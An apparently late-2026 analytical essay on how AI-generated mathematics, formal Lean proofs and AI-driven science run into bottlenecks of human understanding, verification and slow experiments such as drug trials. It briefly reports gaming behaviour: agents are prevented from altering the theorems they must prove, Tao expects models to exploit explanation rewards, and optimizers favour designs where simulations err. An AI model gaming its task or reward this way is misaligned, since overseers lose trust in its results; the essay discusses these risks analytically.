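The queue is a problem only if checking capacity is fixed, and several mathematicians say it no longer is. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) lists the research he and his collaborators formalized in two or three weeks, including a 145-page paper of his own that took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote the code, using subscriptions that cost $200 a month. At the start of each project, the agents state the main theorems and key lemmas in Lean and "freeze" them, so no agent can later make its task easier by changing what it has to prove.

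Taylor has limited programming experience and says he was probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in 2025. Still, after about ten hours of class, he could confidently check that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. He also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six largely independent parts, and he formalizes each one as he goes so that he finds out early if one fails.

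Machines can also clear old backlogs of unverified proofs. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that it was formally verified in November 2026. Axiom says it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. Formalization is also becoming much faster. Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. But the formalizations of 26 textbooks that Meta announced as recently as May turned out to be full of errors.

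These successes are convincing evidence that proofs can be checked, but weaker evidence that statements can be, because Armstrong and Taylor were largely checking work they had written themselves or already knew well. A mathematician who gets a stranger's machine-written paper, with unfamiliar definitions in thousands of lines of code, has a much harder job. Mathematicians can make that job easier by adding definitions to a trusted library, so that nobody has to check them again for each new theorem, but building the library requires careful human work now.

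A proof's size can also make it hard to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and says the current method of rechecking with separate kernels doesn't scale that far. But computing power can be bought, so this limit is easier to overcome than a shortage of experts.

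AI models can also review proofs written in ordinary prose, without Lean. This would shorten the queue, but an AI reviewer can be wrong just as a human reader can, and the arithmetic behind the 450 wrong results applies to it too. The Gemini agent screened its own answers this way, yet most of the answers that experts then graded were wrong. Newer models are surely better reviewers. But a model that checks its own work, or the work of a closely related model, may miss a gap for the same reason the gap arose, so its review is worth less than an independent one.

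Low-effort automatic checking is most feasible where a theorem has a short statement and Mathlib already has the definitions. This is true of much of number theory, combinatorics and analysis, and of many theorems about algorithms. In parts of geometry and algebra, the proofs may be easy to check while the statements still need days of expert attention. In statistics, Lean can verify that a method works if the data meet certain conditions, but not that a particular hospital's data meet them. In biology or medicine there is usually no statement to prove, so candidates have to pass experiments instead.

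## Understanding a proof and building on it

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even when nobody can explain why the theorem is true or what else the argument might prove. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao divided the work on a proof into three stages: generation, verification and digestion. Digestion, which makes up most of integration, means understanding the main ideas, how they connect to earlier work, how a person could have come up with them and which new questions they raise.

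Until about 2025, Tao said, people did most of the work of finding, checking and understanding proofs, so anyone who spent months finding a proof had usually checked and understood it along the way. AI had since made finding and checking much faster but had not sped up understanding, and he called the result "proof indigestion". He suggested a new test of whether a problem is really solved: somebody should be able to give a talk about the proof and take questions from the audience.

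### What digestion produces

Long before AI, people could check a proof without understanding it. Lance Fortnow, who studies how much computing different problems need, recalls an example in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript about the switching lemma, a theorem on the limits of simple circuits, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started presenting the details, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition, and he had none. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

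Digesting a proof separates its important idea from the routine work. Tao described a correct, ten-page AI proof of an Erdős problem in which one of the key lemmas was Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers. A human author would have just written "by Mertens's theorem". The AI stated it as a new lemma and proved it, so readers could easily mistake a routine step for the core of the argument.

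Understanding a proof can also help mathematicians strengthen its result. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, a number he hadn't tried to reduce. An online collaboration improved the parts of his argument separately and brought the number down to 246 in about a year.

In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu reports that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, discussing formal proofs, uses the term "canonization" for rewriting a piece of mathematics so that it is general, reusable and compatible with the rest of the field. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) add that understanding a proof makes it less fragile. One wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but readers who understand the strategy behind it can probably fix the error.

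People also learn from digesting proofs. Tao counts this among the "implicit goals" of research, which nobody had to state as long as solving a problem automatically trained the solver. Henry Bradford, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), worries most that bright young people will no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

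### The Unique Games proof

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which every node must get one of k colors. Each link has a rule that pairs every color at one end with exactly one color at the other. Some networks have a coloring that satisfies 99 percent of the rules, and in others no coloring satisfies even 1 percent. Khot conjectured that, if k is large enough, telling these two kinds of network apart is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for doing so would also solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. He expected the same for any percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

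The conjecture matters because it would limit how good approximate answers can be. The Max-Cut problem is to split a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

OpenAI's proof comes with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, published the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages about the proof from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. She has worked toward a proof of the conjecture for as long as he has known her. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She said that it mentioned earlier work without explaining why the methods applied despite known impossibility results, and that many of its citations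 were irrelevant. The proof relies on a new error-correcting code, unlike those specialists normally use, with a recursive construction she described as crazy.

Moshkovitz made progress by questioning OpenAI's Astra model. Proofs of this kind translate one problem into another using a component called a gadget. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know that the gadget keeps solvable problems solvable (completeness) and unsolvable ones unsolvable (soundness). A well-written paper states both properties in one place, but Astra had to combine claims from all over the manuscript to give her reasonable versions of them.

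She wrote these messages on the first evening, so they show how hard it is to start reading the paper, not how long specialists will need to understand it. She had already begun to digest the paper, and she suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist, which is a new research question. She also expected to learn a lot from what she called the aliens.

Other mathematicians also expected slow work. Henry Wilton counted at least 13 problems on OpenAI's list that he cared about, and thought checking and trying to digest all the proofs would take months. Roman Sauer had an easier start because he recognized a trick of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. He already knew what it does and why it works, so he could see at once that the model had found surprising new uses for it.

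### The dispute over citations

Sauer recognized his trick partly because OpenAI's solutions cited the papers that used it. Two months earlier, mathematicians had complained that OpenAI's August results lacked such citations. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covers the dispute. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the new limit on packing balls in high dimensions depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. He said that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own, which he considered research misconduct.

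The second complaint was about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Astra had constructed the first group known to lack a property called soficity, which roughly means that simpler, finite objects can approximate the group as closely as anyone likes. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and colleagues traced the key step to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. He said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the manuscript, and he blamed the claim in the company's publicity that there had been no progress on the problems in a decade.

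OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. It promised small updates to the paper that week and changed the wording of its announcement.

Miller's complaint is more serious than Fournier-Facio's. Miller alleged that the manuscript itself used his argument without credit, whereas Fournier-Facio mostly objected to the press release. Missing references also make a proof slower to understand, regardless of who deserves the credit. Once Fournier-Facio's colleagues had found the two earlier papers, Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, could summarize the new result for other mathematicians and call it "creative and at the same time elementary".

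### Two results that people understood quickly

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0. In late October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted it. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is roughly a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks very slowly toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c above 0.

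The repository Hexagon labels Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) as mostly AI-generated text, with human understanding of "some parts". Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that within days two outsiders, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof, and he recommends O'Donnell's for understanding the result. Bernardo Subercaseaux also noticed a new consequence, a slightly faster way for an ordinary computer to simulate one that can guess. A month after the announcements, Cook (2026) drew attention to another simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

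Any exponent that grows more slowly than n is enough to refute the hypothesis, so O'Donnell and Kintali could simplify the proof by giving up the best bounds and keeping only what the main idea needed.

The other quick case is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two nearby inputs to the same output, it never sends any two inputs to the same output. (The precise condition is that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero.) In July 2026, Alpöge used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample in three dimensions. The counterexample fits on three lines and sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point.

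Anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation, but it is surprising that the formula works. For a map of this size, about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, and only 360 coefficients can be adjusted to make that happen. Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and by 21 July Tao had rewritten it in more elementary terms in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

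In his version, the input is a linear polynomial together with a quadratic one, and the output is their product, a cubic. Take the cubic x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which equals (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). It's the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

Three different inputs therefore give the same output. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly from 1, 2 and 3. Someone who knows that the linear factor was close to x − 1 can still tell which root belongs to it, so no two nearby inputs give the same output. (Rescaling the two factors would also leave the product unchanged, and Tao adds a condition that rules this out.)

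The remaining step is to cut the construction down to three dimensions. For a well-chosen slice of the cubics, the matching inputs form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could prove this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. His explanation therefore replaced about 1,300 unexplained cancellations with one unexplained fact. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explained which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not their coefficients, while Tao's construction produces both.

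The Jacobian case was quick because there was little to read. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers's distinction between a counterexample, which is a single object, and a proof, which has to cover every case. That distinction can't explain why the 3-SAT case was also quick, because somebody had to prove that the algorithm works on every input. Formal verification doesn't explain the difference in speed either, since the Unique Games proof also has a Lean certificate.

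Attention probably mattered more. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had a whole field's attention for a week, whereas the Unique Games proof came out on the same day as 371 other results. The two cases that were understood quickly also involved famous problems that attracted unusually good explainers, so they are a poor guide to how fast people will understand an obscure result.

### Whether digestion limits research

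If Wilton's "months" means six months, each of the 13 results takes about two weeks to read. At that rough rate, one person would need about 14 years to read all 372 results in the October release, and 29 specialists would need about six months. If companies published as many results every month, about 170 people would have to read them full time. The world has many times that number of research mathematicians, but only a few know any one area well enough to do this.

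Deeper understanding takes longer. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls responsibility for correctness "the cheap half" of the work. The other half is reading a proof, relating it to other work, repairing it and teaching it, which he says takes years. At one year per result, a monthly release would occupy about 4,500 people. When someone at Stanford reminded Tao that mathematicians have always produced clearer versions of opaque proofs, he agreed, but said that this worked because proofs appeared about as fast as people could digest them.

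People also need a reason to do this work. By May, about 20 AI-assisted solutions were waiting for assessment on the Erdős site, many from people who said they had no time to check or explain them. Tao calls this an "incentive gap", because the person who posts first gets the credit and leaves the checking and explaining to others. He imagined a million lines of tangled Lean code proving the classification of finite simple groups, from which people would learn only that the theorem is true. Volunteers might then lose interest in writing a well-organized version. Axiom has since formalized the classification, so mathematicians will soon find out whether he was right. Bessis asked about the same incentives in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), after a summer of breakthroughs announced in casual tweets.

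Whether understanding proofs is a bottleneck also depends on what research is supposed to produce. For Collas, the product of mathematical work is human understanding, which every reader has to rebuild, and theorems are a residue. On this view, understanding limits mathematics by definition, and extra proofs add nothing until somebody understands them. But someone who wants a faster algorithm or a reliable bridge can accept a result that no person understands, provided a machine can apply it correctly.

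Some evidence already suggests that machines can take over part of this stage. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up the October results better than OpenAI's model did, and notes that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI system for help. Some October papers also build on others, including two of the three that OpenAI withdrew. Tao's remark that AI had left digestion unchanged was therefore probably out of date by the fall.

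Tao still doubts that companies can train AI to digest proofs by rewarding it for good explanations. He expects models to exploit whatever the reward measures and write papers that look helpful but emphasize the wrong things. This is a serious problem when the reward depends on how an explanation reads, but it may be less serious when the reward depends on what the explanation lets someone do. For example, Tao and a colleague run a contest that scores short "cheat sheets" by how well they help weak AI models answer true-or-false questions in algebra. Without a sheet, the models get about 55 percent right, barely better than guessing, and the best sheets raise this to between 80 and 90 percent. The example is limited, because the questions cover one narrow topic and a sheet could work without explaining anything to a person.

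### Building on results that nobody has absorbed

If machines keep building on machine results, correctness is the easiest thing to preserve. Suppose each paper in a chain relies on the one before, and each has a 98 percent chance of being sound. A chain of 10 papers then has an 82 percent chance of being entirely sound, and a chain of 50 has only a 36 percent chance. Formal proofs largely remove this problem because Lean checks how each result uses the earlier ones, though people still have to check what the final statement means.

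For some work, people would lose little understanding by leaving the proofs to machines. Tao mentions the branch of number theory that calculates explicit constants, where an improvement to one number should carry through to many others, as in a spreadsheet. He considers this work perfect for AI because it is tedious and teaches people little.

Elsewhere the loss could be large. Without people who understand the latest results, nobody outside the AI companies could judge which ones matter or notice that an idea from one field would help another. Sauer could appreciate the two October solutions because he had spent years using the trick behind them. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. But he adds that this argument for human understanding doesn't apply to anyone who is happy to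 let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

Collas argues that machines, too, depend on digested mathematics. He reports that training on published papers and online forums worked less well than AI companies had hoped, so they paid mathematicians to write new material. This is good evidence about how companies trained earlier models but weaker evidence about the future, because models can now produce large numbers of formal proofs and learn from them. Collas knows of nothing that prevents a machine from inventing its own definitions, though he thinks someone would still have to recognize which ones are good.

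### What mathematicians have asked for

AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has nine members, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. It began when OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board and they decided to form an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), another member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say publicly beyond ordinary confidentiality.

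AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the October release, first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they continue, it recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a proof publish it in the usual way, send it to a journal and give talks. It makes a longer list of requests for proofs that nobody understands yet.

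| Request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Credit related ideas, even if the model found them independently, and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and is exploring alternatives |
| Name the model and publish the prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost | Called it an "internal frontier model", summarized the reasoning for 10 results and estimated the average computing |
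| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Published Lean code for fewer than half of the papers |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of attempted problems |
| Pay for people to understand the results, with existing nonprofits distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

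OpenAI says it drew on this advice, but it rejects the first request and thinks it important to keep testing its internal models on mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) therefore accused the company of ignoring the group's central premise. The association wrote that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Aaronson considers that position untenable because anyone may try to solve an open problem, and nobody could enforce a ban once ordinary subscribers have models this strong.

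The group's other requests don't depend on settling that argument. Companies can meet some of them with little effort, because a model can search for related papers and rewrite a confusing proof before release. That would save each reader from doing the same work with a chatbot, as Moshkovitz had to. Funding is harder to get right. The group wants mathematicians, not AI companies, to decide how to develop human understanding of the results, even when the companies pay for it.

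## Experiments and data in the empirical sciences

A proof can settle a mathematical question because the question is only about what follows from the axioms. In the empirical sciences, a valid derivation can still reach a false conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate the position of an unseen planet that would explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. He later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Newton's theory of gravity is slightly inaccurate that close to the Sun, and Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit without another planet. A proof checker could have accepted both of Le Verrier's derivations, and astronomers could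 only find out which prediction was right by observation.

### Physics calculations for under $3

Derivations in theoretical physics are now about as cheap as they are in mathematics, or cheaper. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, with answers that nobody could look up or guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools but no hints, solved 49 for $116, or $2.33 per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 for $240. At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but in each case the experts found a subtle error in their own solution.

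The problems are deliberately routine. Most extend a known result by a known method, and the grading compares the agent's number with the expert's. A score of 49 out of 50 therefore shows that the agent calculates correctly, but not whether its results match what happens in nature.

The 50 problems vary widely in how much experimental work a calculation can replace. One is to calculate how often axions, hypothetical particles that nobody has detected, would turn into light inside a solid. Experimenters can learn from the answer what signal to look for, but they still have to build the detector. Another concerns a black hole in a kind of spacetime that doesn't describe our universe, so no measurement bears on it directly. A third is to find the pattern that forms when a fluid flows over a flat plate. Engineers have tested the equations of fluid flow for more than a century, so a calculation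 can replace some wind tunnel work.

Chandra and colleagues point out that calculation comes late in the scientific process, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. They think this may explain why, by October, AI agents working alone had produced several notable breakthroughs in mathematics but none in theoretical physics. They also report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents are poor at switching to an easier and equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard.

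### How much sooner a drug would arrive

Drug development is the best-documented case of ideas that are easy to produce but slow to test. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the typical length, cost and success rate of each stage from data for 2000 to 2018. Stages can overlap, so the table gives the time from the start of one stage to the start of the next.

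| Stage | Months | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase I | 16.6 | $7.1 million | 60.2% |
| Phase II | 27.2 | $21.0 million | 35.9% |
| Phase III | 25.9 | $89.3 million | 65.5% |
| Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 16.2 | $2.6 million | 88.3% |

The stages take 9.8 years, and 8.5 percent of the drugs that start them win approval. In discovery, which comes first, researchers choose a protein to target and design a molecule that acts on it. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts this at four to five years for a typical drug and about 18 months for rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung scarring.

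A typical drug takes 14.3 years from start to finish, including 4.5 years of discovery. If discovery took no time and nothing else changed, it would take 9.8 years, or 32 percent less. Insilico's 18-month discovery phase already achieves two thirds of that saving, so a better AI system could save at most another year and a half unless it also shortened the later stages. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the company, told reporters that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

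Trials and review have become slower. They take 7.2 years in the table, but IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and sells data about them, puts the median at 10 years for drugs that finished in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024, so the 2025 figure may partly reflect an unusually slow year. If trials and review take 10 years, instant discovery would shorten the whole process from about 17.1 years to 12.6, or by 26 percent.

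Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). If trials stay the same, instant discovery would bring each drug forward by 4.5 years, but companies would still launch about 79 a year. Raising that number would take either more trials or fewer failures. There is no sign yet of more trials. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counted 4,364 industry trials that finished in 2025, 11 percent fewer than the year before.

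### If fewer drugs failed

At the success rates in the table, one approval requires 8 drugs in Phase I, 4.8 in Phase II, 1.7 in Phase III and 1.1 under review. Multiplying each number by the stage's cost per drug gives $57 million, $101 million, $154 million and $3 million, so a company spends about $315 million on trials and review for each drug it gets approved. The effect of better candidates on these numbers would depend heavily on the stage at which fewer of them failed.

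| Success rates | Approvals per 100 drugs entering Phase I | Spending on trials and review per approval | Approvals for the same spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 12.5 | $315 million | 1 |
| Phase I rises to 75% | 15.6 | $304 million | 1.04 |
| Phase II doubles to 71.8% | 25 | $236 million | 1.33 |
| No drug fails | 100 | $120 million | 2.6 |

Raising the success rate in Phase I saves little, because Phase I is cheap and most of the extra drugs that pass it fail later. Doubling the success rate in Phase II is worth far more. Even if no drug failed, the same budget would buy only 2.6 times as many approvals, since every drug would need an expensive Phase III trial, and each drug would still take 7.2 years.

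That last row is slightly artificial, because the purpose of a trial is to find out whether a drug works. If a company's predictions had come true a hundred times in a row, regulators could reasonably ask for smaller trials, but the company can build that record only by running trials.

### How AI-designed drugs have fared

So far, AI-designed drugs have done better mainly in Phase I, where success matters least. The most cited count, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covers drugs from companies founded around AI. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that in that count, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. With so few drugs, the true Phase II rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

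A more recent comparison found similar results. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drugs at small companies had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for other drugs at similar companies. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare.

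*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase I mostly tests the molecule itself, whereas Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen protein helps patients, which depends on the biology of the disease. AI has become good at designing molecules with suitable drug properties, but that doesn't make the theory of the disease behind them correct. Even the Phase I advantage may be partly due to selection. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI projects work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

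Individual drugs have had mixed results. PharmaVoice reports that Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond Phase I, while a drug from Recursion reduced precancerous growths in the bowel by a median of 43 percent over three months. Takeda had developed that drug, and Recursion's AI found the new use for it. In a small Phase IIa trial of rentosertib, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine.

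According to IntuitionLabs, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis drug, and AIAIAI.FYI expects a decision on it in early 2027 (*AI drug pipeline tracker*). In June it beat an approved rival in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition, since its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

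### Proteins and crystals

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory often took years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and its database held over 214 million predictions by 2024 (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026, in *AI in Drug Discovery*). This is probably the clearest case outside mathematics of a hard research task becoming almost effortless.

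The effects on later work are much smaller. Khairil and colleagues credit AlphaFold with more than 850 additional structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, by 2023. The archive already held roughly 170,000 when AlphaFold was trained on it. They also estimate that AI tools in general have shortened the earliest steps of drug development by 30 to 70 percent, but that a drug's chance of approval once it enters trials has stayed at about 8 to 12 percent.

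It is too early to conclude from drug approvals that AlphaFold made little difference. DeepMind opened the database in 2021, and a drug based on a prediction from that year would typically arrive in about 2035. There are better reasons to expect a modest effect. A drug often depends on how a protein moves, which AlphaFold models poorly. AlphaFold also puts 7 to 20 percent of the side chains (the small groups that stick out from the main chain) in the wrong place, and a drug has to fit around these. Above all, researchers can know a protein's shape without knowing whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

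Materials science has an even larger gap between prediction and measurement. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as stable, meaning that they shouldn't break down into other compounds. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the proposed crystals, about one for every 500 rated stable. Hardly anyone had tried to make the rest, so this ratio is not a success rate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect such gaps to become common because, without more capacity for testing, automated ideas will only move the backlog to the laboratory.

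### Robots, simulations and old data

Laboratories can work through such a backlog faster if robots do the experiments. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all 380,000 stable candidates, and a hundred laboratories would need three. But the robots sped up making compounds more than confirming what had been made. Outside chemists soon disputed the A-Lab's result, arguing that the automatic X-ray analysis had misidentified many of the products and that the laboratory had made no new material.

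Choosing experiments well can help more than running them faster. If a battery company could pick the 100 most promising of the 380,000 crystals, a laboratory like this could try them in a month. In drug development, the most valuable prediction would be which drugs will fail in Phase II, but AI hasn't yet been shown to predict this.

Simulations can do some of this sorting, and AI agents can write them quickly. Tomašev and colleagues give examples where simulation is already indispensable, such as predicting whether a new battery electrolyte will be stable. They warn against treating it as a replacement for experiment, since most simulations are crude approximations. AI makes this problem worse because an agent that searches millions of designs for the best simulated score will tend to find designs for which the simulation is wrong.

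Animal tests have a similar weakness, because an animal is also a stand-in for the patient. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed up 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for sudden injuries, and only 251 showed evidence of leading to human trials. Of the 83 drug therapies in those 251 studies whose fate the review could classify, three were new drugs that won approval for the use tested in the animals. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found that 77 percent of failures in human trials had biological causes, such as harm to patients or lack of effect. They argue for replacing animals with methods such as human tissue grown on chips. Some of these researchers work for groups that oppose animal experiments, and the failures of animal tests don't show that chips would predict better. If chips did, they could raise success rates in Phase II, where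 the gain would be large.

Researchers can also reuse existing data, such as hospital records. AI makes this much easier, but records show what happened to people who received a treatment, not whether the treatment caused it. In many studies of this kind, women who took hormones after menopause had less heart disease. In 2002 a large trial that randomly assigned women to hormones or a placebo found no such protection. The women who chose hormones in the earlier studies had probably been healthier to begin with. Better analysis can correct for such differences if they were recorded, but otherwise it can't correct for them fully.

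### What more intelligence does not shorten

Rentosertib's schedule shows how the time in a trial is divided. Insilico hopes for approval in September 2030, four years after the first dose. Proffitt lists the dates Insilico expects in between, which divide the four years as follows.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 |
| Treating the last patient for 52 weeks and analyzing the results | 13 |
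| Preparing the application | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | 6 |

Only about a year of this depends on how fast the disease progresses. Finding patients takes more than half of it. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each would enroll one patient every four months on average. If the company could enroll everyone in three months, approval could come in October 2028.

Delays like this are common. According to the IQVIA Institute, the median time to enroll patients was more than 16 months in 2025, and the gap between one trial and the next grew by three months. Both depend on money, paperwork, the number of hospitals taking part and how willing patients are to join, rather than on any law of biology, so people could change them.

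Covid vaccines are the best evidence for this view. In 2020 Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and the United States authorized it for emergency use 11 months later. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers in three months. Governments paid in advance, companies overlapped stages that normally follow each other, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Faster design accounted for almost none of the time saved. However, the virus was spreading so quickly that the difference between vaccine and placebo appeared within months. The effect of a drug that slows lung scarring can't be measured that fast, no matter how much a government spends.

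Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the final outcome. Patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the disease rentosertib targets, typically live two to four years after diagnosis, so measuring their breathing gives a result much sooner than counting deaths. This works only if the early sign predicts survival, which researchers must first establish with long trials.

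The supply of patients is harder to change, and good existing drugs can increase the number each trial needs. A new drug has to compete with the best existing treatment, and the number of patients required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference the trial has to detect. If a drug's advantage over an older drug is half its advantage over a placebo, a trial against the older drug needs four times as many patients as one against a placebo. At the pace planned for rentosertib, enrolling 1,280 patients instead of 320 would take almost nine years. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI may design treatments for ever smaller groups of patients, each of which would need its own trial.

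Physical measurement can also become much cheaper. Reading a complete human genome now costs several orders of magnitude less than it did two decades ago because engineers invented better machines, and AI could help invent more. But very large instruments still take many years to build. European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in 1994, and it first collided protons in 2009. An AI system could propose a thousand theories about heavier particles in an afternoon, but physicists could test them only after building a machine powerful enough to produce those particles.

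## Why research productivity falls over time

Later discoveries in a field often take more effort than earlier ones. J. J. Thomson discovered the electron in 1897 with a glass tube on a laboratory bench, while finding the Higgs boson in 2012 took thousands of physicists and a 27-kilometer collider. Economists measure this trend with *research productivity*, the rate of progress divided by research effort. If research productivity keeps falling, a fixed amount of effort produces ever slower progress, and cheap proofs would speed up mathematics only temporarily.

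### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They divide a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They calculate the number of researchers by dividing total research spending by the cost of a skilled worker, so money spent on equipment also counts as researchers.

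Computer chips are a clear example of falling research productivity. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 percent a year. The industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it needed 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell to one eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years.

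| Field | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | Fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 |
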